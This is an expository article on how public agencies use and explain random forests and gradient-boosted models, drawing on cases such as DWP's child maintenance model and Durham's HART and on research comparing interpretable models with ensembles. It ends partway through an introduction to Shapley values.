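# Explaining random forests and gradient boosting in high-stakes public decisions

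## Tree ensembles in public decisions and what explanations are for

A tree ensemble is a statistical model that combines the outputs of many decision trees, often hundreds, into one score. Random forests and gradient boosting are the two main kinds. Both suit tables with one row per person or property and one column per recorded fact, which is how public bodies hold most of their data. The score might estimate the chance that a parent will miss a maintenance payment, or the price a house would fetch.

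Agencies have used these models for various purposes. The National Institute of Justice's *What Is Random Forest Modeling?* (2013) describes a random forest that researchers built for Philadelphia's probation and parole department. The Cook County Assessor's Office, whose area includes Chicago, values homes with LightGBM, a gradient-boosting program. Estonia's employment service gave its counsellors a random forest that estimates a jobseeker's prospects, according to the OECD (2021). Lighthouse Reports found that Rotterdam ranked welfare recipients for investigation with a model that took 315 inputs. The municipality has not used that model since early 2022.

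Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a boosted ensemble on about 100,000 child maintenance cases a month to identify parents who now pay on time but may stop. DWP's *Child Maintenance Service (CMS)* record, published in October 2025, gives the model's main settings, so we use it as a worked case below.

### One tree, then hundreds

A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes/no tests. A case starts at the top, passes through one test at a time and ends in a leaf. The number in that leaf is the case's score.

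In an invented example, a decision tree is built from 1,000 past maintenance cases, in 300 of which the parent went on to miss a payment. The first test is whether the parent paid in full last quarter. Of the 400 who did not, 240 missed the next payment, so their leaf holds 0.60. The tree then tests whether the 600 who did pay in full changed employer in the past month. Of the 100 who had, 30 missed a payment (0.30), as did 30 of the 500 who had not (0.06). A new parent who paid in full and has just changed jobs scores 0.30, and anyone can trace that score to the two tests.

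At each branching point, a computer tries every input and every cut-off and keeps the test that leaves the two resulting groups purest. One common measure of impurity is the Gini index, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of a group with the bad outcome; it is zero when every case in the group had the same outcome. For the 1,000 cases together, it is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. After the test on last quarter's payments, the average over the two groups, weighted by size, is 0.4 × 0.48 + 0.6 × 0.18 = 0.30. If no other test gets below 0.30, the computer puts this one at the top of the tree. It then repeats the procedure inside each group until the groups become too small or the tree reaches the builder's depth limit.

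Single trees are unstable. Every test depends on the tests above it, so a few dozen different cases in the data can change the top test and with it everything underneath. A random forest deals with this by averaging. The builder grows each tree on a random sample of the cases, drawn with replacement, so that some cases appear twice and about 37 percent do not appear at all. At each branching point the computer may choose only from a random handful of the inputs. With B trees, where T_b(x) is the score of tree b for case x, the forest's score is

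F(x) = (1/B) × [T_1(x) + T_2(x) + … + T_B(x)]

Restricting the inputs sometimes prevents a tree from using the best available test, but it can reduce the variance of the trees' average. If each tree's score has variance σ², and any two trees have correlation ρ, the average of B trees has variance ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/B. Growing more trees shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves the first unchanged. The restriction lowers ρ, because trees that have to work with different inputs resemble each other less.

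Durham Constabulary, a police force in the north-east of England, began using a random forest called the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) in 2016. HART forecast whether each arrested person would commit a new serious offence within two years (high risk), a non-serious offence (moderate risk) or no offence (low risk). Its builders grew 509 trees from about 104,000 custody events recorded between 2008 and 2012, using 34 inputs, most of them about past offending. A forest can count votes instead of averaging numbers when the outcome is a category, and HART's forecast was the group that most of its trees predicted. Custody officers saw the forecast when they considered people for Checkpoint, a programme that offered moderate-risk suspects an alternative to prosecution.

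Oswald, Grace and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models*, report that HART was 62.8 percent accurate on just under 15,000 custody events from 2013 that its builders had kept out of the construction data, compared with an estimated 68.5 percent at construction. Accuracy fell most for people who went on to commit a serious offence, from 72.6 percent at construction to 52.7 percent on the later cases. A subsequent trial compared HART's predictions with those of custody officers for people arrested in 2016 and 2017. Thompson (2022), in *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*, reports an accuracy of 53.8 percent for HART and 52.2 percent for the officers.

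The campaign group Fair Trials, which learned through a freedom of information request that HART had profiled more than 12,000 people, likened its 53.8 percent accuracy to flipping a coin. That comparison is unfair, because a blind guess among three groups is right only a third of the time. A tougher comparison is a rule that answers "moderate" for everybody, which would have been right 48.5 percent of the time on the 2008–2012 records. HART was probably a few points more accurate than that rule. Durham stopped using HART in September 2020. According to Thompson, the force's reason was the resources needed to keep refining and refreshing the model under proper ethical and legal oversight.

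Gradient boosting also adds up trees, but grows them in sequence. The builder starts with the same score for everyone, say the overall rate of missed payments. The computer then works out the remaining error for each past case. A parent who missed a payment (recorded as 1) and whose current score is 0.3 has an error of 0.7; a parent who paid (recorded as 0) with the same score has an error of −0.3. The next tree predicts these errors from the inputs, and the computer adds a fraction of its output to the running total:

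F_m(x) = F_(m−1)(x) + η × h_m(x)

Here h_m is the new tree and η is the fraction, usually set well below 1 so that no single tree corrects too much. The computer then recalculates the errors and grows another tree. For a yes/no outcome, the running total F is in log-odds, and the formula 1/(1 + e^(−F)) converts the final total into a probability.

Each tree in a random forest is a complete, if rough, predictor of the outcome. In a boosted model, the 900th tree predicts only the errors left by the previous 899 trees combined, so it means almost nothing when read on its own.

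### Why nobody can read the result

The invented tree above has three leaves, so a person can hold all of it in mind. With a second three-leaf tree, a case can land in up to nine combinations of leaves. With ten such trees, there are up to 3^10, or 59,049. Many of these combinations cannot occur because the trees test overlapping facts, but identifying which ones requires working through them.

Real ensembles are far bigger. DWP trains its maintenance model for 1,500 rounds with XGBoost, a widely used boosting program, and lets each tree grow to a depth of nine tests. A tree of that depth has at most 2^9 = 512 leaves, so the model has at most 1,500 × 512 = 768,000 leaves, nearly four times the roughly 200,000 records it was trained on. Each parent's score is the sum of 1,500 leaf values, reached through up to 13,500 tests. The actual numbers of leaves and tests will be lower because many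 branches will stop before depth nine. DWP also trains a new model every month, so anyone who learned how one month's model works would have to start again the next month.

HART was larger still by one measure. Oswald and colleagues, who include one of its builders and a member of the Durham force, count more than 4.2 million decision points, or over 8,000 per tree. Reading them all at one per second would take about 146 eight-hour days.

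The owner of a tree ensemble can open its file and read every test and leaf value. Oswald and colleagues point out that Durham could have published all of these for HART, but they doubt that it would have helped, given the effort a reader would need. Publishing a model meets one worthwhile demand for openness, because outsiders can then run tests on it, but the person in custody still does not know why the forecast was "high".

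### From a score to a decision

A score affects a case only when someone attaches an action to it. One way is to set a threshold, such as 0.7, and send every case above it to an officer. DWP's maintenance tool works roughly like this, sorting cases into high, medium and low bands before caseworkers see them.

The other common way is for the agency to rank all cases by score and act on the top k, where k is the number its staff can handle. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable machine learning for public policy*, draw on more than 100 projects with governments and nonprofits, and in their experience such staffing limits are typical. One mental health team could reach only 200 people at a time, and a team of housing inspectors could visit around 300 buildings a month.

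The natural measure of success is then precision at capacity:

precision at capacity = (correct cases among the k highest scores) ÷ k

Amarasinghe and colleagues give the example of homes with lead hazards. If 5 percent of homes have a hazard and inspectors visit 100 at random, they will find about five. If a model with 30 percent precision chose the 100 homes, they would find about 30. That is six times as many, though about 70 visits would still find nothing. Overall accuracy would be a poor measure here because a model that flagged no homes would be correct for 95 percent of them.

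Published figures often omit how many cases staff can review. DWP reports a precision of 0.79 for May 2025 and refuses to register any new model that scores below 0.62. Because 47 percent of its records were non-compliant, 0.79 is a clear gain. But about 40 caseworkers face around 100,000 scored cases a month, or about 2,500 each. The precision that matters to them is the precision among the cases they actually get to, which the published figure does not give. Precision could well be higher near the top of the list.

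Amarasinghe and colleagues warn against the usual practice of splitting old records at random into training and test sets, because the model then trains on information from after the events it has to predict. Testing on a later year, as HART's evaluators did, is safer. HART's accuracy fell from 68.5 percent in the construction estimate to 62.8 percent on the later year, which suggests how much a construction estimate can overstate performance.

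Ranking also changes what there is to explain. Under a fixed threshold, the outcome depends only on the model and the facts about a person, while under a top-k rule it also depends on everyone else's scores. A tenant's building can have the same score in March and April but get a visit in only one of those months if other buildings' scores change. Even a complete explanation of the building's score would not include the reason for that difference.

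### Two routes to an explanation

An agency that wants reasons for a model's output can get them in two ways. It can use an interpretable model, which a person can read in full, such as a short scorecard, a small tree or an additive model (one that sums a separate curve for each input). The model itself is then the explanation. Or it can train an ensemble and apply a separate method afterwards to explain the output, which is called post-hoc explanation. DWP takes the second approach, running SHAP, a method that divides a score among the inputs, on each prediction and showing caseworkers the inputs that contributed to the risk.

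Both approaches have drawbacks. Amarasinghe and colleagues observe that interpretable models tend to need a small set of carefully prepared inputs, which is hard to produce from policy data. A single project may combine jail bookings, ambulance call-outs and mental health files, each counted over the past six months, the past year and the past five years. Post-hoc methods leave the ensemble unchanged, so they don't reduce its accuracy. However, their explanations are usually approximations and may not match what the model does when its inputs change. This problem, called poor fidelity, cannot arise with an interpretable model.

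Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one case, such as why this parent scored 0.8, while a global explanation covers the whole model, including which facts tend to raise scores and for whom. A small tree provides both, since the path to a leaf explains the case and the full diagram explains the model. An ensemble needs a different method for each. Amarasinghe and colleagues judge the global methods to be less developed, because it is hard to summarize a very complicated function briefly and accurately.

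Whether an agency needs the ensemble in the first place depends on what else would have predicted about as well. The usual way to make this precise is to define the set of near-equal models, which statisticians also call the Rashomon set. Let L(f) be the error of model f on some agreed data, let F be the family of models under consideration, and let f* be the best one found. For a small margin ε,

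near-equal models = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

The set contains every model whose error is at most the best model's error plus the margin. If the best model is wrong on 14 percent of cases and the margin is one percentage point, the set includes every model that is wrong on 15 percent or fewer. Both the margin and the measure of error are choices. Two models can make the same number of mistakes overall and still put different people in the top k.

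DWP's tool looks like a real instance of this. The department tried ten alternatives to XGBoost, including logistic regression, random forests and a single decision tree. It chose XGBoost for its results, running time, complexity and consistency across different data, but noted that accuracy varied little among the tree-based methods, which, read literally, include the single tree. The record gives no figures for the alternatives and doesn't say how large the single tree was, so we can't safely conclude that a readable model would have been good enough. Still, a department whose candidates are this close has some freedom to choose among them on other grounds, which could include ease of explanation.

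### Five uses, and who needs each

Whether a model is explainable depends on what people want the explanation for. The most useful list of purposes for public agencies comes from Amarasinghe and colleagues, who distinguish five uses and specify a user and a goal for each.

| Use | Who uses the explanation | What it should achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Developers | Expose errors in the data or the model before anyone relies on it |
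| Adoption | Senior officials and regulators | Give enough understanding of the whole model to judge whether it deserves trust |
| Whether to intervene | Caseworkers, inspectors and others who act on scores | Help them spot wrong scores, so that precision at capacity rises |
| How to intervene | The same staff | Help them pick the kind of help or action that fits the case |
| Recourse | The person affected | Help the person dispute errors, or see what feasible change would alter a later decision |

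Their running example is a police department's early-warning system, which ranks officers by their risk of involvement in an incident such as unjustified use of force. Suppose a global explanation shows that the model relies heavily on a code for how a past case ended. The department finalizes that code long after the incident, so the model was trained on information from after the event it is meant to predict. Developers call this leakage, and an explanation that exposes it has served its purpose even if nobody outside the technical team could understand it.

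The senior officer who decides whether to adopt the model needs explanations in the language of policing, such as "a high number of investigations in the last 15 years". A developer might be content with "positive first principal component of the arrest code", but it would not help the officer. Explanations are only part of what earns trust. *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the same paper, also mentions stable predictions, staff training and staff involvement in building the model.

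Staff deciding whether to act on a score are meant to use its explanation to spot when it rests on something silly, but an agency may choose not to show them one. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* record describes a fraud model for advance benefit payments that sends high-risk requests to staff mixed with a control group of other requests. (DWP withholds the model's architecture, so it may or may not be a tree ensemble.) Staff see no score and do not know that a model made the referral. The arrangement guards against staff deferring to the model and gives the department a fair comparison, in which the model finds fraud risk about three times as effectively as random selection. But staff can't catch the model's mistakes by looking at its reasons, so they have to catch them from the case itself.

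Choosing an intervention requires more from an explanation. If a police officer's score is high mainly because of recent dispatches, and the records show one high-stress call after another, a supervisor might move the officer to calmer duties for a while. The model has not established that this would help. The explanation shows which inputs raised the score, and someone who knows the work has to judge whether changing them would change the outcome.

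In a well-known medical case, a model of death from pneumonia gave asthma patients low risk scores because hospitals routinely gave them more intensive care, which the model's data did not record. The explanation of the model worked very well for debugging because it led the researchers straight to this fault. But a doctor who took the same explanation as advice on treatment would have sent home the patients who most needed attention.

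Amarasinghe and colleagues' last heading combines two goals that are better kept apart. Recourse in the narrow sense means changing one's circumstances to get a different decision, while contestation means showing that the decision was wrong. An explanation that lists age as the main factor may be accurate and help a caseworker, but it offers no recourse because people cannot change their age. It could still support contestation if the agency has recorded the wrong date of birth.

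The list has limits because the authors drew it from their own projects and conversations and built it around early-warning systems, where an agency picks people or places for attention. A property assessor has to value every home, so "whether to intervene" has no obvious counterpart, while debugging and contestation matter a great deal. The list still works well as a checklist, mainly because it makes users ask who will do what with the explanation.

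Amarasinghe and colleagues also rated the evidence that existing methods serve each use. The top rating required a study that showed improved outcomes on a real task, with real data and the people who do the job. They generously rated each class of methods by its best member, but as of early 2023 no class had earned the top rating for any use. They found no user studies for recourse. Most of the research had tested explanations on simplified problems, often with paid online workers who had no expertise in the field, or had measured only how well the explanation matched the model.

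An explanation can be adequate for one use and fail another, so an agency has to check each use separately. DWP's maintenance tool shows caseworkers "potential actions", such as work still open on the case, separately from background information. That is a sensible design for deciding how to intervene, and DWP asks caseworkers whether they find it useful. But the record describes no explanation for the paying parent, and DWP says it keeps the ordinary appeals process because the caseworker, not the model, makes the decision. The SHAP output on the caseworker's screen would not help a parent who wanted to know why the caseworker had called or whether the file behind the call was accurate.

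## Checking whether a simpler model would do

If an agency finds a readable model that performs as well as its ensemble, it can use that model and no longer needs a separate method to explain the ensemble. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that such models usually exist for tabular data, and that unreadable models therefore should not be used for decisions that seriously affect people. Her argument includes a claim about explanations and a claim about accuracy, and either could be false even if the other is true.

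### Rudin's argument

Rudin notes that a post-hoc explanation is often a second, simpler model that imitates the original. If the imitation matched the original on every case, the agency could use it and discard the original. An imitation kept alongside the original must therefore differ from it on some cases. If the two agree on 90 percent of cases, the explanation is wrong for one person in ten, and a caseworker has no way of knowing which people those are.

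An imitation can mislead even when its outputs nearly match the original model's. Rudin's example is a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the American data, so an imitation that used race could reproduce most of the predictions. Its explanation of a forecast would then include the person's race, although the original model did not use race. Rudin thinks the news organization ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a commercial risk tool used in American courts. ProPublica fitted a linear model to the COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in it, and concluded that race mattered in COMPAS.

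This reasoning works best against imitations of a whole model. An explanation of a single case can be exactly right without reproducing the model anywhere else. For example, anyone with access to the model can run it to test the claim that "this parent would have scored below 0.7 if last quarter's payment had been complete." Shapley values summarize a model's outputs and do not compete with it as a predictor, so the worry with them is mostly about what they leave out.

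Rudin also objects that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge, which she suspects many judges don't know. A judge reading a short scorecard would see that the charge was missing and could allow for it. Her other practical complaint is that COMPAS needs more than 130 items of information. If staff mistype 1 percent of entries, independently of each other, the chance of at least one mistake on a form with 130 entries is 1 − 0.99^130, or about 73 percent, compared with 3 percent for a form with three entries. This is an argument for using few inputs, though, and an ensemble with few inputs would benefit just as much.

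Rudin claims that complex and simple models are about equally accurate on properly prepared tables of meaningful inputs. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, the methods differed by at most 1 percent on any fixed version of the data. The team gained more by reading the results, finding faults in the data and trying again.

Her best-known example is a model that predicts re-arrest within two years. A program called CORELS produced it. The complete model predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences, and it predicts no arrest for everyone else. Its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida.

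That result is weaker evidence about tree ensembles, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and Rudin says it would probably be readable if its owner published it. This secret tool with 130 inputs had no advantage over three rules, but a well-tuned boosted model might have had one. Rudin also says she has yet to find a high-stakes problem that needed an unreadable model. She has worked on many, so this is some evidence, but it is one researcher's experience.

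She proposes two rules for governments. The stronger would forbid an unreadable model wherever an interpretable one performs equally well. The weaker would require anyone who introduces an unreadable model to publish the accuracy of interpretable methods on the same problem. DWP's maintenance record gives no figures for the alternatives, so it would fail even the weaker rule. The weaker rule seems better to adopt first, because no official has to decide what "equally well" means and outsiders get the numbers they would need to argue about it.

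### Why noisy outcomes leave room for simple models

*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2022) offers a general reason for accurate simple models to exist, based on the set of models that perform almost equally well. That would make Rudin's experience less surprising.

Models can be treated as points, with models that behave alike lying close together. Suppose every complex model has a simple model within a distance δ, and the near-equal set (the models nearly as accurate as the best complex one) can hold B non-overlapping balls of radius δ. Each ball must contain a simple model, so the set contains at least B simple models. A larger set can hold more balls, which raises this minimum.

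A cruder version is easier to quantify. If N simple models are scattered at random among all models, and r is the share of all models that are near-equal, the chance that none of the simple models is near-equal is about (1 − r)^N. With 100,000 simple models, that chance drops to half a percent when r is only 0.0053 percent.

Real shares seem to be far smaller. Semenova and colleagues estimated them for 38 public datasets, using decision trees seven tests deep, and even the "large" ones were around 10^−37 percent. At that size, the random-scatter calculation would need more than 10^39 simple models. The calculation is useful for intuition, but an agency can't rely on it for reassurance about its own data.

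The experiments are more useful. Semenova and colleagues ran five standard methods on each dataset, including logistic regression, random forests and boosting. Wherever the near-equal set was large, the five methods performed within about 5 percentage points of each other. They sometimes performed alike when the set was small too, so similar performance doesn't prove that the set is large, but it gives an agency an easy first check. If several very different methods do about equally well, a search for a simple model is probably worth the effort. The agency still has to measure the accuracy of any simple model it finds, because a gap of 5 percentage points would mean 5,000 more wrong classifications on DWP's 100,000 monthly cases.

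Noise matters because it makes good models hard to tell apart. Whether a parent misses next month's payment depends partly on things that no record contains yet, such as a redundancy next week. A little arithmetic shows the effect. Flip each yes/no outcome at random with probability ρ, where ρ is below one half. A model with error e then has an expected error of

ρ + (1 − 2ρ) × e

so the gap between any two models shrinks by the factor 1 − 2ρ. Take two models with errors of 10 and 14 percent. After 30 percent of the outcomes flip, their errors are 34 and 35.6 percent. With a margin of two points, only the first used to count as near-equal, and now both do.

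In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), Semenova and other colleagues describe a longer process that leads to the same result. Noisy outcomes widen the gap between a model's performance on its training data and its performance on new data. The analyst notices this gap and restricts the search to simpler models, a larger share of which perform nearly as well as the best one among them. This process depends on the analyst's decision to restrict the search, so it doesn't occur if the analyst keeps using deep trees.

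This reasoning has several limits. Random flips cannot be expected to shrink the near-equal set, but Semenova and colleagues point out that they may not enlarge it either, if no other model was close enough to join. Large sets also turned up in datasets that models predict very accurately, so noise isn't their only cause. For noise in the inputs, the researchers checked a conjecture numerically but did not prove it. It implies that the set is large when two groups' values follow bell curves that overlap heavily, as they expect in data on reoffending and loan defaults.

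The simple family must also be able to approximate the complex one, as *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) states explicitly. A scorecard with five yes/no items will not come close to a good model of house prices in a city where the value of a garage depends on the neighbourhood. When the near-equal set is small, we can't tell from the theory whether a good simple model exists.

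### Readable models worth trying

A sparse scorecard gives points for a few facts and adds them up. Rudin shows a five-item scorecard that estimates the risk of re-arrest within three years of release. Being 18 to 24 at release adds a point, as do three facts about prior arrests, and being 40 or older subtracts a point. A total of 1 corresponds to a risk of 50 percent, and a total of 3 to 88.1 percent. The card lists the risk for each total, so users don't need the underlying formula, 1/(1 + e^(−(score − 1))).

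People have long made such cards by hand, or by rounding the weights of a logistic regression, which Rudin says tends to cost accuracy. A program called RiskSLIM looks for the best card directly. It picks whole-number points between −10 and 10 for each input so as to minimize

average log loss + λ × (number of inputs that get points)

Log loss is larger when the model gave a lower probability to what actually happened, and λ is the penalty for each additional input. With 20 inputs there are 21^20 possible scorecards, about 3 × 10^26. The program has to rule out nearly all of them by proof, which is why good scorecards were hard to find until recently.

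Methods for building small trees have improved in a similar way. The usual procedure never revisits a test once it is chosen, so a poor first choice stays in the tree. Rudin says such trees might use 200 conditions where five would do. An optimal-tree program compares whole trees and minimizes the error rate plus λ times the number of leaves. If λ is 0.01, an extra leaf must lower the error rate by at least one percentage point to be included. An agency that has tried only the usual procedure has not fairly tested whether a small tree would do.

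Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, tried an optimal-tree program on credit data from FICO, the American credit-scoring company. In 8.1 seconds it found a tree with seven leaves that was about 72 percent accurate. Boosted trees reached 72.3 percent, a random forest 69.7 and logistic regression 73.1, each give or take about two points. FICO had released the data for a contest in explaining unreadable models, and the organizers had assumed that accurate readable ones did not exist. However, the sample appears to consist of difficult cases with a high risk of default, and the theory would predict simple and complex models to perform about equally well on such noisy problems.

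Explainable boosting machines keep the boosting but give up most of its freedom. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* lists them among the interpretable options for lenders. Each new tree is very small and may test only one input, and the computer takes the inputs in turn. After many rounds it gathers all the trees that tested, say, the number of weeks since a job change. Because they all depend on that one number, they add up to a single curve. The whole model is

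F(x) = β + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + … + f_p(x_p)

where β is a constant and each f_j is the curve for one input.

In an invented maintenance case, every parent starts at −1.0 in log-odds. An incomplete payment last quarter adds 1.2, a job change three weeks ago adds 0.5, and a long record of earlier payments subtracts 0.3. The total is 0.4, which converts to a probability of 60 percent. A caseworker can read each of these numbers off a printed curve.

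The drawback of the formula above is that inputs cannot freely modify each other's effects. It gives a job change the same effect for reliable and unreliable payers, while a boosted tree nine tests deep can combine up to nine inputs. A builder can add a term for a particular pair of inputs and draw it as a heat map, but each map adds to what people must read. Fifteen curves are manageable, but three hundred curves and fifty heat maps are too many, even if textbooks class the model as interpretable. Curves are also harder to interpret when inputs overlap. If a model includes both income and tax paid, the computer can divide the effect between them in many ways, so neither curve means much on its own.

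### Running a fair comparison

A comparison is fair only if the simple models are developed as carefully as the ensemble. Rudin complains that researchers often tune their own method and neglect the ones they compare it with, because journals prefer large improvements. An agency that has already paid for an ensemble may also be tempted to neglect the simple models.

All the candidates should be compared using the same training records and the same later test period. They should include the agency's current method, even if it is a rule of thumb. In 2026 they should also include a tabular foundation model, which is a neural network pretrained on many other tables. Rudin, Semenova and their colleagues did not test one in the comparisons above, so the near-ties they found involve only older methods.

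The main measure should be precision at capacity, although it is noisy when k, the number of cases selected, is small. Suppose an ensemble's top 200 cases include 88 correct ones and a scorecard's include 80. If the two lists share 150 names, the difference comes entirely from the other 50 on each list, where the ensemble had 28 correct and the scorecard had 20. Two equally good models would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. It helps to repeat the test on several later periods and to decide beforehand how many correct cases the agency would give up for a model it can read.

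Old records can also lack outcomes. If investigators visited only the people the old method flagged, nobody knows what they would have found elsewhere. If a new model ranks different people highly, there are no outcomes to check those rankings against.

Nielsen, Raaschou-Pedersen and colleagues (2025) avoided most of these problems in *Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy*, a study of Danish college admissions. They trained models on 376,802 students who entered higher education between 2006 and 2016, and tested them on 47,404 who entered in 2017. The models used school grades and the chosen programme to predict whether a student would complete the degree. Denmark had recently decided to cut university places by about 10 percent, so the researchers asked which tenth of each programme's admitted students each method would have turned away. All the students had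 enrolled, so their outcomes were known.

Denmark ranks most applicants by grade average and some by human assessment. The table compares the results of these rankings with those of four models. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen graduate above a randomly chosen dropout, so an AUC of 50 percent is no better than guessing.

| Ranking method | AUC, 2017 students | Non-graduates among the 4,025 turned away |
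|---|---|---|
| Grade average or human assessment | – | 1,744 (43.3%) |
| Logistic regression | 68.5% | 2,121 (52.7%) |
| Gradient boosting | 68.5% | 2,135 (53.0%) |
| LSTM (an older neural network for sequences) | 67.4% | 2,162 (53.7%) |
| Transformer (the design behind large language models) | 69.6% | 2,257 (56.1%) |

Boosting beat logistic regression by 14 students out of 4,025. These figures don't justify using the tree ensemble instead of logistic regression. Replacing the existing rankings with any of the models mattered much more than which model was chosen.

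The case for the transformer is stronger, because it identified 136 more non-graduates than logistic regression did. Nielsen and colleagues value the corresponding extra graduates at about $31 million a year in tax revenue. Some of that advantage may come from better inputs, since the transformer received each grade in order while the logistic regression and the boosted model received averages. An analyst could try giving a simple model some of this detail, such as whether grades were rising or falling.

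The logistic regression that Nielsen and colleagues call inherently interpretable is too large for anyone to keep in mind as a whole. It gives separate weights to study programmes and school specializations, and the training data contained 1,173 programmes and 2,234 specializations. An applicant could still get an exact breakdown of their score. But a clear formula would do little for the 1,904 people whom the model would have turned away and who went on to graduate.

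### Do people understand the simpler models better?

The case for readable models assumes that people can read them. In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption and the models' accuracy on two problems. In the education problem, a school has to find pupils likely to fail their final year and can offer tutoring to a quarter of them. The data cover 1,044 Portuguese pupils. In the housing problem, a tax office has to find homes worth at least $645,000 and can inspect a quarter of all homes. The data cover 21,613 sales in King County, Washington.

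The researchers trained three kinds of tree ensemble and four simpler models. The two versions of linear regression scored the same, so they share a row here.

| Model | Education: accuracy | Education: precision in top 25% | Housing: accuracy | Housing: precision in top 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Random forest | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Extra trees (a variant of the random forest) | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
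| Logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Linear regression | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Decision tree | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.78 |

The best ensemble and the best simple model were about one point apart in overall accuracy on both problems. Among only the cases there was capacity to act on, they tied in education, but XGBoost led by seven points in housing, a difference that overall accuracy didn't show. If that lead is real, XGBoost would produce nearly 380 more correct visits out of roughly 5,400, the number needed to visit a quarter of the homes.

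The size of the lead is open to doubt, however. Bell and colleagues also report recall, the share of expensive homes that each model's list contained. If the lists were all the same length, models with equal recall would also have equal precision. XGBoost and the random forest both had a recall of 0.77, but XGBoost's precision was 0.85 and the random forest's was 0.78, so the lists may have differed in length. XGBoost led the best simple model by three points in recall. If assessors could inspect only a tenth of the homes, its lead in precision was one point, 0.95 against 0.94.

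The comparison had other weaknesses. Bell and colleagues tested the models on random portions of the same data rather than on data from a later period. Two of the education inputs, absences and past failures, included data from the year the models were supposed to predict. The researchers acknowledge this leak and argue that it helped all the models equally, which is plausible but untested.

The survey included 168 people who worked in American schools and another 168 from the property rental and leasing industry. Each person saw one ensemble and one simple model, in random order. The ensemble was a random forest, with or without SHAP charts, and the simple model was a linear regression or a decision tree. Both models came with a list of the inputs that mattered most to the model overall, and the simple model also came with its formula or tree diagram.

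Participants first predicted how the model would classify a given pupil or house. They then named the input that most influenced its classifications overall. Finally, they rated how well they understood the model and how confusing they found it.

The difference between ensembles and simple models was not statistically significant on either task (p = 0.30 for the first task in both surveys, and 0.09 and 0.11 for the second). People predicted outputs best with a random forest, shown without SHAP in the education survey and with SHAP in the housing survey. They did worst on the second task with the decision tree. Of the 76 housing participants who answered about the tree, 30 chose living area, 24 chose area above ground and 20 chose the house's grade. Of the 88 who saw the forest with SHAP charts, 75 chose the grade.

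Bell and colleagues conclude that the two groups of models did not differ on any of their four measures of explainability, but their own statistics contradict this. Participants in both surveys found the simple models significantly more confusing, and those in the housing survey also reported significantly different levels of understanding for the two groups. The researchers suggest that a formula or diagram gives people more to be confused by. That fits the results, and it implies that a tree diagram may itself need explaining.

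The lack of a significant difference does not establish equality, and these tasks were narrow. Someone who knows nothing about a model can still guess that it will rate a huge, well-built house as expensive. The list that everyone saw already contained the answer to the second task, so people with only the list had less to distract them. The question was also vague, and naming the test at the top of a tree is a reasonable answer because every case passes through that test. The researchers admit that some participants misread the question as being about the particular house they were shown.

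Participants spent about nine or ten minutes on the survey questions, and their answers had no consequences. They did not have to find an error in a record, decide whether to overrule a score or tell a homeowner why an inspector was coming. Rudin's argument depends on what a determined person can check in a readable model, and a short survey provides little evidence about that. The survey does suggest that staff will need training to benefit from a readable model.

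The survey also gives little support to the idea that the most accurate model can be the most explainable. Respondents did not see XGBoost, which led in housing, or the logistic regression, which tied with XGBoost in education. The random forest they did see had the same precision at capacity as the linear regression in education and the decision tree in housing.

A model that people can read does not necessarily work. The city of Amsterdam built Smart Check, a model for its welfare system, as an explainable boosting machine and abandoned it after a pilot. The curves of such a model show how each recorded fact changes the score. They do not show whether past investigators, whose findings the model learned from, looked harder at some groups than at others, or whether the model finds more real problems than caseworkers would without it. To find out whether it does, an agency has to follow up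 outcomes, ideally with some cases chosen at random, as DWP does with its model for benefit advances.

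## Computing Shapley values for a tree ensemble

An agency that keeps its tree ensemble will usually explain each score with a feature attribution, a list of numbers showing how much each input contributed. This is the predominant approach to explaining models, according to *Explainable AI needs formalization*. DWP's maintenance tool uses SHAP, the best-known family of attributions, which applies a rule from game theory for dividing joint winnings. The rule requires calculating a person's expected score from only part of their file. Several defensible ways of doing this exist, and they can give the same person different reasons for their score.

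### The formula and its guarantees

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a group's winnings among its members. The members join one at a time, and each member's share is the average change in the group's winnings when they join, taken over every possible order of joining. For a model, the members are the inputs and the winnings are the score.

Let N be the set of all n inputs, and let v(S) be the expected score given only the inputs in S. The Shapley value of input i is

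φ_i = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The second bracket is the change when input i joins the inputs in S. The first is the share of the n! orders in which exactly those inputs come before i. With two inputs there are only two orders, so

φ_1 = ½ [ v({1}) − v(∅) ] + ½ [ v({1,2}) − v({2}) ]

where v(∅) is the expected score with no information about the person.

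Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, whose journal version followed in 2020, brought the method to tree ensembles. They list three guarantees:

- Local accuracy: the values add up to the person's score minus v(∅).
- Consistency: if a model changes so that an input's contribution stays the same or grows in every set, its Shapley value does not fall.
- Missingness: an input that never changes v gets zero.

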